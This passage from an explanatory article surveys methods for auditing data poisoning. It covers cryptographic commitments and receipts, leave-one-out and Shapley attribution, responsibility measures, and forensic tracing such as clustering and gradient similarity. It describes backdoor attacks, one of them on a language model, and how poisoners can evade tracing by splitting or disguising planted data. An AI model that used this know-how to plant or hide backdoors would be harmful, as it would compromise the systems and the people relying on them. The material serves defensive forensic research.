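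The value g(β) would reveal a little about the scans, so the hospital adds a random number to it and commits to that number as well. The servers see only the total. A more serious assumption is that someone destroys the secret number used to set up KZG, the commitment scheme in Arc's implementation. Anyone who kept that number could help a hospital pass off different data as the original, although the number would not expose anyone's scans. Lycklama and colleagues suggest generating the setup under MPC or letting the auditor do it. The second option is simpler, but the hospitals then have to trust the auditor to destroy the number.

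### What the proofs cost

Lycklama and colleagues compared their check with the two older methods on four tasks, using three computing servers. Their abstract reports that Arc is up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more concise. The table gives the time for secure training on a local network and the time each type of proof added.

| Task and size of model | Secure training | Added by Arc | Added by SHA3 | Added by Pedersen commitments |
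|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Recognising digits, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Reading comprehension, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

The largest speed-up is in the bottom row, where Arc takes 11 minutes and Pedersen commitments take 16 weeks, almost 15,000 times as long. The gain in size is also relative to Pedersen commitments, which need 5 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 11 gigabytes for the reading task, while a service user's receipt takes 720 bytes with Arc. Arc has a smaller advantage over SHA3. Its proofs were about 110 to 145 times faster in these training runs, but its receipts were slightly longer than SHA3's 608 bytes. An operator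 who would otherwise use ordinary hashes can therefore expect to cut the time spent on proofs by about 99%, but the training itself takes as long as before.

These figures are for servers that follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the messages. The threat model also allows servers to cheat, which is harder to handle. In the experiments that covered dishonest servers and slow connections, Arc still never added more than 1.35 times what one pass through the training data requires. Lycklama and colleagues estimated some of the longer training times from a few batches and extrapolated some of the results for the older methods.

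The checks slow predictions proportionally more than training, which takes much longer to begin with. They take at least ten times as long as the prediction and add between a few seconds and a few minutes. A clinic can probably wait that long for a scan result, but a fraud filter approving a card payment could not. Much of the delay comes from converting the secret pieces from the 64-bit numbers that suit machine learning to the very large numbers that the check requires. The servers can avoid repeating most of this work by converting and checking the model once and keeping the result. The older methods are even slower, and with SHA3 a single CIFAR-10 prediction took more than thirty hours over a long-distance connection.

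The gap narrows during the audit itself, because the servers have to check old commitments but don't have to create new ones, and creating them is the slowest part of the Pedersen method. For larger models, that method came close to Arc's speed. Arc's main advantage is therefore that it reduces the work of preparing for audits, which the parties must do in every training run and with every prediction, even though an audit may never happen.

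Secure training is currently a bigger obstacle than the receipts. The largest model in the experiments took 5.4 days for one pass through only 2,500 examples. Lycklama and colleagues didn't test audits of that model with dishonest servers and a slow connection, because this would push current techniques to their limits.

### Other kinds of proof

Cerebro's audits examine one dataset at a time and don't cover the model or its predictions. They would be enough to check whether one hospital had submitted duplicate scans, but they are poorly suited to traceback, which requires the auditor to connect the clinic's scan with the model and compare all ten hospitals.

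The size of Cerebro's commitments would also be a problem. CIFAR-10's training images contain about 154 million numbers, so the 5 gigabytes of commitments reported for that dataset come to roughly 32 bytes per number. Ten hospitals with 5,000 scans each, at 50,000 pixels per scan, would contribute 2.5 billion numbers, which at that rate would require about 80 gigabytes of commitments. Every clinic would need access to the commitments to request an audit.

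Under MPC, the servers' joint signature is reliable because at least one of them is honest and would refuse to sign a false result, but when one firm trains the model with all the scans readable on its machines, no other party can stop it from signing a false result. Arc therefore requires the firm to supply a *proof-of-training*, a cryptographic proof that the committed model results from running the agreed program on the committed data with the committed random numbers. Anyone can verify it without seeing the data or the model. A similar *proof-of-inference* covers predictions that one firm calculates on readable data. These proofs have become more efficient, but Lycklama and colleagues timed training and auditing only under MPC, so their results don't show how long a proof-of-training would take.

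*Proof-of-learning* is meant to be easier to produce than proof-of-training. The trainer keeps a log of the training, and a verifier repeats parts of the work to check whether the log is plausible. The method relies on heuristic assumptions about how hard such a log would be to fake, whereas proof-of-training relies on established cryptographic assumptions. The verifier also needs the original training data and may have to repeat many passes through it. If the data must stay secret, the repetition has to run under MPC, which makes proof-of-learning unattractive for private audits. It might suit an investigation of the kind Shan and colleagues envisage, in which the auditor can read the training data anyway.

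### Genuine evidence and guilt

If every check succeeds, the auditor knows that the model returned "benign" for this scan, and that this model came from these ten datasets. The receipt doesn't prove that the scan came from a patient, or that "benign" was the wrong answer. A service user can't invent a prediction, but could try to frame a data owner by making up a scan and submitting it to get a valid receipt.

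A failed check does not prove poisoning. The hospital identified by an identifiable abort may have withheld its data to hide an attack, but it may also have lost a disk or restored its archive from a backup in which somebody had since corrected a few labels. Changing a single number makes the proof fail, and the audit servers cannot determine how large the change was or why it happened.

The hospital that planted the scans can pass every check by submitting the same poisoned data again, because its commitment has covered those scans from the beginning. But the checks prevent it from replacing them now that the error has come to light, so the auditor can still look for them with whatever scoring method the parties have agreed on.

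Commitments can also clear a hospital of some suspicions. If an intruder on the training servers adds scans to the hospital's data after the hospital has committed to it, the data will no longer match the commitment, and the servers will detect the mismatch before training starts. But if the intruder broke into the hospital's own archive before the commitment, the hospital will have unknowingly committed to the planted scans and signed for them. The same is true if the hospital bought the planted scans in good faith from a contractor. The receipts look identical in all these cases, so investigators would have to turn to the hospital's access logs, its contracts and the people who handled the data.

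## What mathematics says about blaming one party among several

Once the auditor has genuine evidence, the natural way to test a hospital is to train the model again without its scans and see whether the error disappears. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, write this *leave-one-out* test for a data source i as

V(D) − V(D − {i})

where D is the full training set and V is a score for the model that a given set produces. They use accuracy as the score. For traceback, V can be 1 if the model makes the error and 0 if it doesn't. A hospital then scores 1 if its removal cures the error and 0 if it makes no difference.

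Suppose there are only three hospitals, A, B and C, and A is honest. If B alone planted scans, the test works, giving B a score of 1 and the others 0. But suppose B and C both submitted the same planted scans, and either set is enough to cause the error. If only one of them is removed, the model still learns the error from the other's scans. Removing A doesn't prevent the error either, so all three hospitals score 0 and the test fails to identify B or C as a culprit.

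People who use the test to price data have the same problem. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of two copyright owners with nearly identical data, who would both score close to zero. The operator could instead remove hospitals in groups, since removing B and C together would fix the error. With ten hospitals and up to four culprits, that means testing as many as 385 groups. The auditor would also have to look for the smallest group that works, because removing an honest hospital along with the guilty ones usually still fixes the error.

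Whether the test fails depends on how much poison is left after the removal. If three data owners each plant 250 documents, removing one owner's data leaves 500, twice the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. If two owners plant 125 each, removing one owner's data may well stop the attack. The test is therefore most likely to miss attackers who plant more than they need.

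### Theorem A.2

Rose and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the test fails even if the retraining is perfect. Their Theorem A.2 concerns two data distributions, clean (μ_c) and poisoned (μ_p). Let Θ_c be the set of all parameter settings with the lowest possible loss on the clean data, and Θ_p the corresponding set for the poisoned data. If at least one setting belongs to both sets, then for every α between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints,

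arg min L(θ; αμ_c + (1 − α)μ_p) = Θ_c ∩ Θ_p

The left-hand side is the set of best models for a mixture in which a fraction α of the data is clean. The right-hand side is the set of models that are best on both kinds of data, and α doesn't appear in it. So the best models are the same whether poisoned data makes up 1% of the mixture or 90%.

The proof starts from the loss on the mixture, which is α times the clean loss plus (1 − α) times the poisoned loss. A model in both sets minimizes both losses, so no other model can have a lower mixture loss. A model that does worse on one loss has a higher mixture loss, because it can't go below the minimum on the other.

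In the three-hospital case, suppose the datasets are the same size and those of B and C consist entirely of the same planted scans. The clean share α is then 1/3, and it rises to 1/2 when the auditor removes B. The theorem gives the same best models in both cases, and all of them fit the planted scans. α reaches 1 only when the auditor also removes C. The theorem then no longer applies, and the model has no planted scans to fit.

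The main assumption is that one model can be best on both kinds of data. This is plausible for a backdoor, because honest scans don't contain the trigger and a flexible model can treat marked scans separately. It is false if the hospitals give the same scan different labels. If A labels a scan "malignant" and B and C label it "benign", the model with the lowest loss (under the usual loss function) gives "benign" a probability of 2/3. Without B, the probability falls to 1/2, so removing B visibly changes the model's output. A subpopulation attack comes closer to this case, since it puts false labels on scans that resemble honest ones.

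With clean-label attacks such as Witches' Brew, a model could fit all the planted images and still label the target correctly, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the error would persist after retraining.

The theorem also assumes that training finds a best model, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. Research on *importance weighting*, which multiplies the loss on chosen examples, gives some idea of how much this matters. Giving an example a weight of 2 has much the same effect as adding a second copy of it. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports tests of weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from no weighting, as one would expect from the theorem.

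In the same experiments, however, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that early stopping and strong regularisation keep the parameters from growing indefinitely, so the model may never fit all its training data and the weights continue to matter. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that L2 regularisation restored the effect in one CIFAR-10 task but not in another test, where the classes were unequal in size. Removing one of several poisoned datasets is therefore more likely to have a visible effect if the operator stopped training early or regularised strongly, but an auditor can't rely on this. Rose and colleagues present the theorem as a minimal theoretical example, and their experiments measure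 approximate unlearning instead of retraining.

### Approximate unlearning

Retraining the model once for every suspect takes a lot of computation, so an auditor may prefer to update the finished model instead. In the version that Rose and colleagues analyse, the auditor continues training it on one hospital's scans, with each label replaced by equal probabilities for all the classes. This trains the model to favour no class on those scans. The auditor then measures the loss on the misclassification event, treating the wrong label as correct. A large loss means that the model now gives the wrong label a lower probability, which suggests that the hospital's scans contributed to the mistake.

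Rose and colleagues derive a formula for an ideal model whose probabilities exactly match its training data. They also assume that the trigger never appears in clean data. After the auditor unlearns a malicious hospital, the probability of the wrong label is

p + (β/(1 − α))(1/C − p)

Here p is the probability of the wrong label before unlearning, C is the number of classes, α is the clean share of the training data, and β is the share that the auditor unlearns. If the auditor unlearns a malicious hospital's data, all of that data is poisoned, so β/(1 − α) is the fraction of the poison that the hospital supplied. If the auditor unlearns an honest hospital's data instead, the probability stays at p.

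The table applies the formula to ten classes and a perfect backdoor (p = 1). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability.

| Whose data the auditor unlearns | Part of the poison | Probability of the wrong label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only malicious owner | 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| One of two equal malicious owners | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| One of four equal malicious owners | 1/4 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
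| An honest owner | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With four malicious owners, the model still returns the wrong label after the auditor unlearns one of them, because that label's 0.775 is far more than any other class can have. An auditor who checked only the label would clear all four, but the loss of 0.25 still distinguishes each of them from an honest owner.

Approximate unlearning therefore works better here than perfect retraining, which under Theorem A.2 would leave no difference to detect. Retraining omits B's scans, while the unlearning update uses them to make the model respond less to the trigger. This also weakens what the model learned from the other owners' copies.

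The gap is narrower when the backdoor is weaker, because unlearning pulls the probability towards 1/C and a weak backdoor is already close to that value. If p is 0.2 and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.8 equally, each of them has less than 0.09, so the model still makes the mistake. Unlearning one of four malicious owners lowers p to 0.175 and raises the loss from 1.61 to 1.74. This gap of 0.13 is about half the gap for the perfect backdoor, and ordinary variation between honest owners could hide it. An attacker can exploit this by making the planted labels inconsistent, which badly damaged the method when Rose and colleagues tried it.

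The formula also gets more complicated if honest scans resemble the event, as they do in a subpopulation attack. Unlearning an honest hospital then replaces some correct labels with an even spread of labels, which makes the wrong label slightly more likely.

Retraining and approximate unlearning can give different results even if the auditor carries out both perfectly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested for this kind of difference on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could calculate the effects accurately. Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of increasing their weight. The order also changed when they measured the model's raw score for a class instead of its loss. An accused hospital could therefore reasonably ask which change the auditor made and what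 the auditor then measured.

### Degree of responsibility

The leave-one-out test asks whether a hospital made the difference given everything the others did. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, also consider what would have happened if some of the others had acted differently. They define a party's *degree of responsibility* as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that isn't a cause at all gets 0. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority gets 1.

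If B and C hold the same planted scans and either copy is enough to cause the error, the error depends on B's data only once the auditor removes C's, and vice versa. Each case takes one change, so B and C each get 1/2. A gets 0 if no combination of removals makes the error depend on its data. If the attack needs both sets of planted scans, removing either hospital's data eliminates the error, so B and C each get 1.

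For an accusation, whether a hospital's score is above zero matters more than how large it is. If four hospitals supplied interchangeable poison, each enough to cause the error, each would score only 1/4, and a threshold of 1/3 would clear them all. In practice, though, accusing every hospital with a positive score would be risky, because retraining on the small amount of data that remains after others are removed might eliminate the error by chance and make an honest hospital appear decisive.

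The degrees are not shares of the damage either, since they add up to 2 when B and C are both necessary. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law sometimes lets a victim recover the full loss from one of several wrongdoers, so a degree of 1/2 wouldn't necessarily halve what B owes.

The basic definition also doesn't account for how much each party contributed. Chockler and Halpern suggest dividing a party's weight by its own weight plus the weight of the other changes needed. Suppose B planted 400 scans and C planted 100, and either set alone was enough to cause the output. If weight is the number of scans, B would get 0.8 and C 0.2. But the auditor would first have to know which scans were planted.

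The definition has some support from psychology. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the definition predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the underlying definition of cause with a related legal test, Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. B's planted scans would pass, because B's scans and the training process are sufficient without C, but would not be if the planted scans were removed.

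Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of *blame* as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose B bought its scans from a contractor and thought there was a 1% chance that they were poisoned. If B's degree of responsibility in that case would be 1/2, its degree of blame is 0.005. A court might instead ask what B ought to have believed. If a routine check would have raised the probability to 60%, B's degree of blame becomes 0.3, although the scans and their effect on the model are the same.

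### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. To apply it to traceback, imagine that the hospitals join the training set one at a time, with the operator retraining after each arrival. A hospital's value is the average change in V when it joins, taken over every possible order. For n data owners, this equals

φ_i = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|)

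The sum covers every group S that doesn't include hospital i, |S| is the number of hospitals in the group, and (n−1 choose |S|) is the number of groups of that size.

If either B's or C's poison is enough to cause the error, adding B's data causes it when the training set is empty or contains only A's data, but changes nothing once C's data is present. B's sum is 1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0, and dividing by three gives 1/2. C also gets 1/2, and A gets 0. If the error requires both sets of poison, B's data matters only when C's is already there. B's sum is then 0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1, which again gives 1/2 after dividing by three.

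The table compares the three methods, with the scores in the order A, B, C.

| Source of the error | Leave-one-out | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B or C, either is enough | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| B and C, both are necessary | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for a fair value. A source that never changes the result gets zero, sources with identical effects get equal values, and a source's values for separate tasks add up to its value for the tasks combined. These conditions determine the formula except for a constant multiplier. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) includes a fourth condition, efficiency, under which the values of all sources add up to the total being divided. Efficiency makes the Shapley value better suited than the degree of responsibility to splitting a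 fixed bill, but it isn't needed for ranking suspects.

Efficiency also lets attackers dilute their scores. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that duplicating an entire dataset halves the total value of the original, and *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) derives a similar rule for interchangeable examples, which share their group's value equally. Four hospitals with interchangeable poison would therefore get 1/4 each. A threshold of 0.3 would catch three such attackers but miss four, and the operator doesn't know in advance how many there are. Unusual data can score highly. In a small artificial dataset in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the only point without close neighbours had the highest value. If an honest hospital's unusual scans contributed to an error, the hospital might stand out more than attackers with interchangeable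 poison.

When Ghorbani and Zou searched training sets for wrong labels, the Shapley value found them sooner than leave-one-out, which did little better than random inspection on two of the three models. They also valued data from 22 British health centres by its contribution to predicting disease. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative, meaning that its data tended to make predictions worse. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that its patients differed from the general population. Overall, older people were more likely to develop the disease, but Nottingham's patients who developed it did not differ significantly in age from those who didn't. An operator who treated the negative value as evidence of poisoning could therefore have accused an honest centre.

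Computing the Shapley value exactly requires a model for every possible group of data owners. Three hospitals form seven groups, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. If each training run took 15 hours, as secure training on CIFAR-10 did in the Arc experiments, ten hospitals would need about 21 months of computing. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes approximations, as do Ghorbani and Zou. Ghorbani and Zou add data sources one at a time in random orders, stopping each order once the score is close to that of the full training set. For ten hospitals, 100 complete orders would take 1,000 training runs, almost as many as the exact calculation, so most of the saving would have to come from stopping early. Estimates from 100 orders would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.04 for a true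 value of 1/4.

Finding the degree of responsibility can require a similar search through groups, and both methods need the original scans, which the hospitals may have deleted. Gradient similarity avoids the search. Rose and colleagues point out that, for fixed model parameters, a planted scan gets the same score whether or not another hospital holds a copy. C joining the attack therefore doesn't lower B's score, provided the saved checkpoints capture the planted behaviour.

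## Experiments in which the investigator can read all the training data

An auditor who can read every scan can use the clustering method of Shan and colleagues, which groups scans by their effects on the model, regardless of who supplied them. If hospitals B and C both planted scans for the same attack, those scans should end up in the same group, and the auditor can remove them together without testing the hospitals one by one or in combinations. The auditor needs the suppliers' names only after finding the suspicious scans.

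### Sorting and discarding

At the start, the whole training set is under suspicion. The auditor computes a gradient for each scan, but replaces the scan's label with equal probabilities for all the classes, which Shan and colleagues call the NULL label. This gradient,

∇ℓ(F(x), NULL)

where F is the finished model and x the scan, estimates how the parameters would change if the model forgot that scan. Forgetting an honest scan moves the model back towards its untrained state. Forgetting a planted one moves it towards a state in which the attack doesn't work. The auditor needs only the parameters of the model's last layer, and in a test on ImageNet a random 0.1% of those gave almost the same accuracy as 5%. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then divides the scans into two groups with similar gradients.

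To decide whether a group D₁ is innocent, the auditor unlearns it by training the model further to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) over D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over D − D₁

where D is the full training set and y is a scan's ordinary label. The first sum makes the model forget the group, and the second preserves its answers on everything else. The auditor then measures the loss on the clinic's scan, treating the wrong label "benign" as correct. If the loss is no higher than before, the auditor discards the group as innocent, divides the remaining scans into two new groups and repeats the test. The procedure ends when the auditor can't discard either group, and the scans still under suspicion form the result.

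In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the average loss before unlearning was 0.09, a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. Unlearning an innocent group reduced the loss to 0.02, or 98%, because planted images then had a larger share of the influence on the model. Unlearning a planted group raised the loss to 6.91, or 0.1%, far below the 10% that Rose and colleagues' formula gives for ten classes. The probability is probably lower because the second sum keeps training the model on honest images that resemble the input and carry its correct label.

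Shan and colleagues support the test with a theorem about ideal models. Let α be the clean share of the data before the auditor removes a group and α⁻ the clean share afterwards, and let L and L⁻ be the corresponding losses on poisoned inputs. They prove that

(α − α⁻)(L − L⁻) ≥ 0

If removing a group lowers the loss, the clean share of the data can't have risen. Rose and colleagues state the same conclusion for a loss that stays the same, but then the left-hand side is zero for any α⁻, so the inequality doesn't constrain α⁻. This happens in their Theorem A.2, where one model is best for every mixture. A second theorem covers models trained step by step, but it assumes a convex loss (shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips), which neural networks don't have. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

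### Why the method looks for groups

A more direct approach would be to score each scan separately. *Influence functions* estimate how the loss on the event would change if one example had been missing from the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the score as

(1/n) g_event · H⁻¹ g_i

where n is the number of training examples, and g_event and g_i are the gradients for the event and for example i. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. For a model with ten million parameters it has 100 trillion entries, so software can only approximate the calculation. The formula also assumes a strictly convex loss and a model that has reached its lowest point.

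When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation timed out after 15 days on four graphics processors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also reports that influence functions, applied directly, fail to identify poisoned examples in deep networks.

Shan and colleagues attribute their poor results on CIFAR-10 to the small effect of any single planted example. An auditor could test groups of examples instead, but can't try every possible group, because each additional training example doubles the number of groups. Clustering makes the search manageable. The auditor only has to find out whether the error persists without a particular cluster, not how much any single example contributed.

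### Precision and recall on six attacks

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks in nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 successful attacks for each combination. Three use false labels: BadNets, Trojan (which optimises the trigger), and a physical backdoor that uses a real pair of glasses as the trigger for a face-recognition model. The other three are clean-label attacks: Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope, which each target one unaltered image, and a backdoor that makes a malware detector classify malicious programs as harmless.

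| Attack and dataset | Poisoned share | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan, celebrity faces | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor, faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
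| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Clean-label attacks took more work to trace because their planted examples lie closer to benign ones. Tracing Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 took an average of 10.7 rounds of clustering, compared with 3.2 for BadNets. The times are for one graphics processor. Spreading the slowest trace over five machines reduced its time from 209 minutes to about 50.

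The planted examples that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. When Shan and colleagues repeated the physical backdoor attack without them, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of planted examples at random. The missed examples may still matter to an operator who wants to find every attacker, because the method could miss an accomplice entirely if that accomplice's examples happened to be ineffective.

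Shan and colleagues also adapted four existing defences for use after an attack. Spectral Signature looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal representation of the training examples, and Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then searches for it in the training set. Both had precision between 91% and 99% against BadNets and Trojan. Against the physical backdoor, Spectral Signature's precision fell to 43%, and Neural Cleanse found no trigger. Against the malware backdoor, Spectral Signature's precision was 2% and Neural Cleanse's was zero.

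The other two defences, Deep k-NN and L2-Norm, look for outliers among the internal representations. Their precision on Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew was between 34% and 58%, which is far too low for an accusation because around half of the flagged examples would not be poisoned. Examples chosen at random from a training set with 1% poison would give a precision of about 1%, so Shan and colleagues are too harsh when they compare these defences to random guessing.

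### Attempts to evade the method

The abstract of *Poison Forensics* mentions four measures against tracing, but the introduction mentions six. The chapter on evasion supports the higher number. It describes five countermeasures, though its illustration shows only four, and then tests what happens when the attacker plants more data. For these tests, Shan and colleagues assumed the attacker could read all the training data and knew how the tracing method worked.

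In most of the tests, the attacker could make tracing slightly less accurate only by making the attack much less effective. When the planted faces in the Trojan attack had to resemble benign ones more closely, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the precision of the trace fell only to 95.9%. Adding harmless decoys reduced precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then succeeded only 21% of the time. This drop in precision of 5.7 percentage points is larger than the maximum of "less than 4%" given in the paper's overview.

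When the Trojan attacker divided the planted examples into two dissimilar groups, the attack's success rate stayed above 97%. But tracing precision and recall also stayed at about 97% or higher, because examples that served the same purpose still clustered together. Combining two triggers in one input didn't help the attacker either. Even when planted examples made up half the training set, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

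These are good results, but the team that built the method also designed most of the attempts to defeat it. The tests also included only attackers who tried to hide their own data, not ones who tried to frame someone else.

### Comparing gradients at saved checkpoints

Gradient similarity gives every training example a score without any further training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a version called TracIn. If one small training step on example i, with learning rate η, changes the parameters from θ_old to θ_new, the loss on the event falls by approximately

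ℓ_event(θ_old) − ℓ_event(θ_new) ≈ η g_i · g_event

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Since the auditor computes g_event with the wrong label, a positive product means that training on example i made the wrong answer more likely. The auditor adds up these amounts over every step that used the example to get its total influence.

As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, this calculation is exact only if the program trains on one example at a time, which would be far too slow. The checkpoint version, *TracInCP*, instead compares every training example with the event at each saved checkpoint:

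TracInCP(i) = Σ_t (η_t / b) g_i,t · g_event,t

Here t runs over the checkpoints and b is the number of examples in each training step. Using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

The checkpoint version, TracInCP, has an advantage when several hospitals supply the same planted scan, because it gives identical examples the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the step-by-step version can give them very different scores, depending on when the program used each one.

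Hammoudeh and Lowd also found a weakness that TracInCP shares with influence functions. Planted examples reinforce one another, so the model often learns them quickly and their loss drops close to zero. Their gradients then become very small, so the dot product is small even if they point in the right direction. A clean example that the model still gets wrong has a large gradient and may score higher. Shan and colleagues attributed the failure of influence functions to the small contribution of each planted example. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's account, planted examples also score low because the model has learned them so well as a group.

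Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. They call the result *gradient aggregated similarity*, or GAS:

GAS(i) = Σ_t (η_t / b) (g_i,t · g_event,t) / (‖g_i,t‖ ‖g_event,t‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This example uses a model with two parameters and two checkpoints, with η_t / b equal to 1 at both. The table gives made-up gradients for the clinic's scan, a planted scan and an honest scan that the model handles poorly.

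| | Clinic's scan | Planted scan | Honest scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the early checkpoint | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 0) |
| Gradient at the late checkpoint | (0, 1) | (0.03, 0.04) | (4, 3) |
| TracInCP | – | 5 + 0.04 = 5.04 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| GAS | – | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

TracInCP ranks the honest scan first because that scan's gradients are much longer, while GAS ranks the planted scan first because its gradients are closer in direction to the event's.

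### How well GAS found planted examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd first tried an unrealistically easy case. They trained 30 networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 photographs plus 150 images of handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane. The zeros in the training set were obviously responsible, but none of the four existing estimators consistently placed them among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked frogs highest. With the correction for length, all the estimators ranked zeros in the top five.

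They then tested GAS on four published attacks. The auditor removed the training examples with unusually high scores, retrained the model, and repeated this until the chosen event no longer received the wrong label.

| Attack | Planted examples | Planted examples removed | Honest examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 1% of about 3,000 | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image recognition | 150 of 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
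| Poisoned film reviews | 50 of about 67,000 | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label attack on one image | 50 of 25,000 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Honest examples vastly outnumber planted ones, so even the small percentages in the last column make up a large share of what the auditor removed. In the film reviews, 0.02% is about 13 honest examples, or a fifth of all removals. In the image backdoor, honest images made up more than a quarter of removals. These mistakes hardly matter to an operator who wants to repair the model, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, but they would matter a great deal to a data owner whose name appeared beside those examples.

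The 65.1% also measures repair, because the auditor stopped as soon as the target image received the right label. That left about 17 planted images in the training set. An investigation that stopped at the same point could miss a second data owner who supplied those 17. An operator looking for everyone involved would need to keep searching, at the risk of flagging more examples from honest data owners.

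Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS against an attacker who tries to evade it, using this clean-label attack, on which GAS had done worst. They measured the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every planted example ranks above every honest one. The attempt to evade GAS reduced this area from 0.73 to 0.68. In one of the four pairs of classes, removing 17.5% of the planted images was enough to correct the label, leaving the other 82.5% in the training data.

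They expect GAS to struggle if the planted examples are too few to stand out, or so many, perhaps 10% of the training set, that they no longer look unusual. Shan and colleagues' clustering worked in tests where planted examples made up 10% and even 50% of the training set, so the two approaches may complement each other.

The common shortcut of saving only the last layer's gradients may lose useful evidence in some cases. In two backdoor attacks, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the event's gradient. Which of the two layers dominated depended on the attack. However, Shan and colleagues obtained high accuracy using only the last layer's gradients.

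The same scores can help find failures that nobody has reported, so an operator who has traced one attack could use them to look for others. An input is suspicious if an unusually large number of training examples have a very strong influence on it. For three of the four attacks, this test almost always ranked the attacker's targets as more suspicious than ordinary inputs.

### Later methods for finding examples

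*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, February 2026) uses distances between images instead of gradients. The method clusters the model's internal representations of the training images and flags those close to the misclassified image. Against the Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10, it reached 99% precision and 95% recall, about the same as Shan and colleagues' results for that attack and dataset. But Bullseye Polytope works by surrounding the target with planted images in this same representation, which makes it a favourable test for the method. The reported results cover no other attack.

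*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports a backdoor test with a different trigger for each class. The planted images made up 1% of the training set, with 50 in each class, and the task was to find those matching a given event. An information-theoretic score found nearly all of them, while influence-based methods performed poorly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a similar failure of gradient-based methods in a language model.

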